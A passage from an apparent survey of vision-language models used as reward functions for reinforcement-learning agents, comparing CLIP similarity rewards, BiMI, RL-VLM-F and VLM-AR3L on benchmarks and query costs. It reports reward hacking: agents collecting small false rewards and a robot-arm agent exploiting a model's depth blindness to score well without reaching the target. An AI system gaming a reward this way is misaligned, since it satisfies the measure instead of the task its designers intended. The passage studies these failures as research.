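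r = max(b − p, 0)

Here b is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is low enough to accept about 90% of a set of known correct pairs. The agent receives the reward for each instruction only once, and then the pointer moves to the next instruction, so the agent can't collect small false rewards indefinitely.

Here p is the current instruction's share of all detections under the previous version of the policy. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of detections, its reward falls to 0.4, while an instruction with 5% gets 0.95. The subtraction comes from a simplified measure of mutual information, which is how much the agent's behaviour reveals about the instruction. A detector that responds to almost everything provides little of this information. The formula resembles *MineDojo*'s DIRECT, which subtracts the probability of a random guess rather than p.

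The threshold limits false negatives but not false positives. If many incorrect pairs score as high as correct ones, they will pass too. BiMI also creates a new problem, since one false positive is enough to make the program skip an instruction.

The next table gives BiMI's scores, with DEIR alone for comparison. "Binary only" leaves out the subtraction:

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
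|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, binary only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, binary only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The paper reports that BiMI raised scores by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Both averages depend mainly on Minigrid, where BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score. In Crafter, BiMI lowered both models' scores because an agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI gives smaller rewards for instructions it detects often.

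DEIR alone is a more useful baseline, since an exploration bonus needs neither instructions nor an encoder. Adding a BiMI reward to DEIR clearly helped only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it raised the score by more than 50% and agents took the first key more often. In Minigrid the addition made almost no difference, so BiMI had removed most of the harm there. In Crafter the combined reward still did much worse than DEIR alone.

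*MARVL* states that BiMI has not effectively solved false positives. Its main experiments don't include BiMI, so this is a judgement rather than a measured result, though the Crafter scores support it. *MARVL* also describes how agents accumulate small scores for irrelevant actions, which is why it gates low scores.

### Asking which image is better

Another approach replaces the encoder with a model that generates text. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows a model such as Gemini or GPT-4V two images from the agent's experience. The model describes how well each image achieves the goal, then picks the better one or answers that there is no difference. A small reward network learns from these answers, using the same formula for pairwise probabilities as *MVR*. SAC trains the agent on this network's rewards, and the program updates the rewards of old steps whenever the network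 changes. Wang and colleagues report that this did much better than CLIP, RoboCLIP and a version that asked the large model for a score from 0 to 1. Their seven tasks included balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth.

Later replications narrowed the gap somewhat. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP and RoboCLIP performed better than Wang and colleagues had reported. It also found that *RL-VLM-F* performed worse than reported on a task where a football must be pushed into a goal.

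Chen and colleagues repeated six of the seven tasks for *VLM-AR3L* (July 2026). The accuracy columns show how often each model correctly judged whether the second of two images was closer to the goal. The success columns show results after training, averaged over three runs:

| Task | CLIP accuracy | Gemini accuracy | Success with CLIP | Success with *RL-VLM-F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 67% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
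| Straighten a rope | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a glass of water | 48% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Push a football into a goal | 56% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 47% | 87% | 67% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 7% | 84% | 33% | 100% |

VLM-AR3L also reached 100% on all six tasks. For the drawer, CLIP gave the correct image the higher score only 7% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Yet one of the three drawer runs apparently learned to open it, and all three rope runs learned to straighten the rope with a reward barely more accurate than guessing. The evaluation made such successes easier because Chen and colleagues tested the best saved version from each run, so an agent that learned a task briefly and then lost it would still count as successful.

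On the four Minecraft tasks, *RL-VLM-F* averaged about 45%, compared with 35% for CLIP and 76% for VLM-AR3L. The difference between *RL-VLM-F* and CLIP is uncertain because *RL-VLM-F*'s results varied widely between runs.

VLM-AR3L adds a network that compares the current frame with the one 16 steps earlier. It gives a reward of 1 for progress and −1 for regress, but only if its result stays consistent when the two images are swapped. Without this check, performance fell noticeably. The comparison also helps with goals that no score for single frames can express. In a small test, an agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Every full circle brings it back to the same frame, so a fixed score per frame can't keep rising. An agent with the comparison reward learned the task, while one with a score per frame failed.

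### Was CLIP a fair baseline?

Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with images of 336 by 336 pixels and the plain cosine as the reward, without negative prompts or goal-baseline regularization. Their encoder is much smaller than ViT-bigG-14, the only one with which Rocamonde and colleagues could train a humanoid to kneel. A ViT-L-14 model failed completely in those tests. The results from Chen and colleagues therefore show that text-generating models beat a mid-sized CLIP with the simplest reward, but not that they beat the best similarity reward available.

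In other respects the test of CLIP was fair. On the robot and control tasks, the prompts described the finished state, such as "The drawer is opened", which suits a model trained on captions. The researchers also started the robot-arm tasks with the gripper near the object and centred the object in the picture. CLIP still ranked the drawer images backwards, and it isn't obvious that a larger model would fix that.

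Chen and colleagues left out RoboCLIP because Wang and colleagues had reported poor results for it. The 2025 replication found better results, so this reason is now weaker.

### What each query costs

Chen and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per query for CLIP and 0.02 for MineCLIP on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Six text-generating models took between 0.20 and 1.17 seconds, except the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which took over 10. These timings don't apply to Gemini, which provided the labels for their main results, because it runs on Google's servers.

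The number of queries matters as much as the time for each. VLM-AR3L asks for only 50 comparisons per 1,000 steps, because its small networks compute the rewards in between. *Large Reward Models* queries a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model every ten steps and reuses the answer until the next query. At the published speeds, the cost works out as follows:

| Reward | Seconds per query | Queries per 1,000 steps | Total seconds |
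|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP at every step | 0.03 | 1,000 | 30 |
| VLM-AR3L with Phi-3.5 | 0.38 | 50 | 19 |
| *Large Reward Models*, progress score | 0.36 | 100 | 36 |
| *Large Reward Models*, comparison with reasoning | 7.09 | 100 | 709 |

The timings for *Large Reward Models* come from a faster card, and the table leaves out the time needed to train the small networks. CLIP would also be faster in practice, since it can score large batches of frames at once. Still, a text-generating model doesn't have to make training much slower if a small network learns from its outputs. That network also gave better results than using the large model at every step, probably because it smoothed out some of the large model's errors. The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests a similar approach, with a small model for frequent updates and a large one for important or uncertain moments.

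### Text-generating models make false judgements too

A text-generating model can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Large Reward Models*, the researchers scored 60 attempts by a real robot at each of four tasks and retrained the robot mainly on the attempts with high scores. With scores from an unmodified Qwen3-VL, success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 60 trials to 11. With scores from their fine-tuned version, it rose to 37. But with the unmodified model's scores, success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 5 trials to 57.

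In a 2025 student project at Stanford, an agent had to move a simulated robot arm to a target, with a reward from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. When the gripper moved parallel to the image, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the gripper's closeness to the target. When it moved towards or away from the camera, the correlation was −0.2. The agent exploited this weakness by learning to place the gripper on the line from the camera through the target. More than 80% of its final positions were close to that line, in front of the target or behind it, and it reached the target only 7% of the time.

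The students then trained an agent with a front view in half of the simulations and a side view in the other half. A position that looked right from the front now usually looked wrong from the side, and the success rate rose to 41%.
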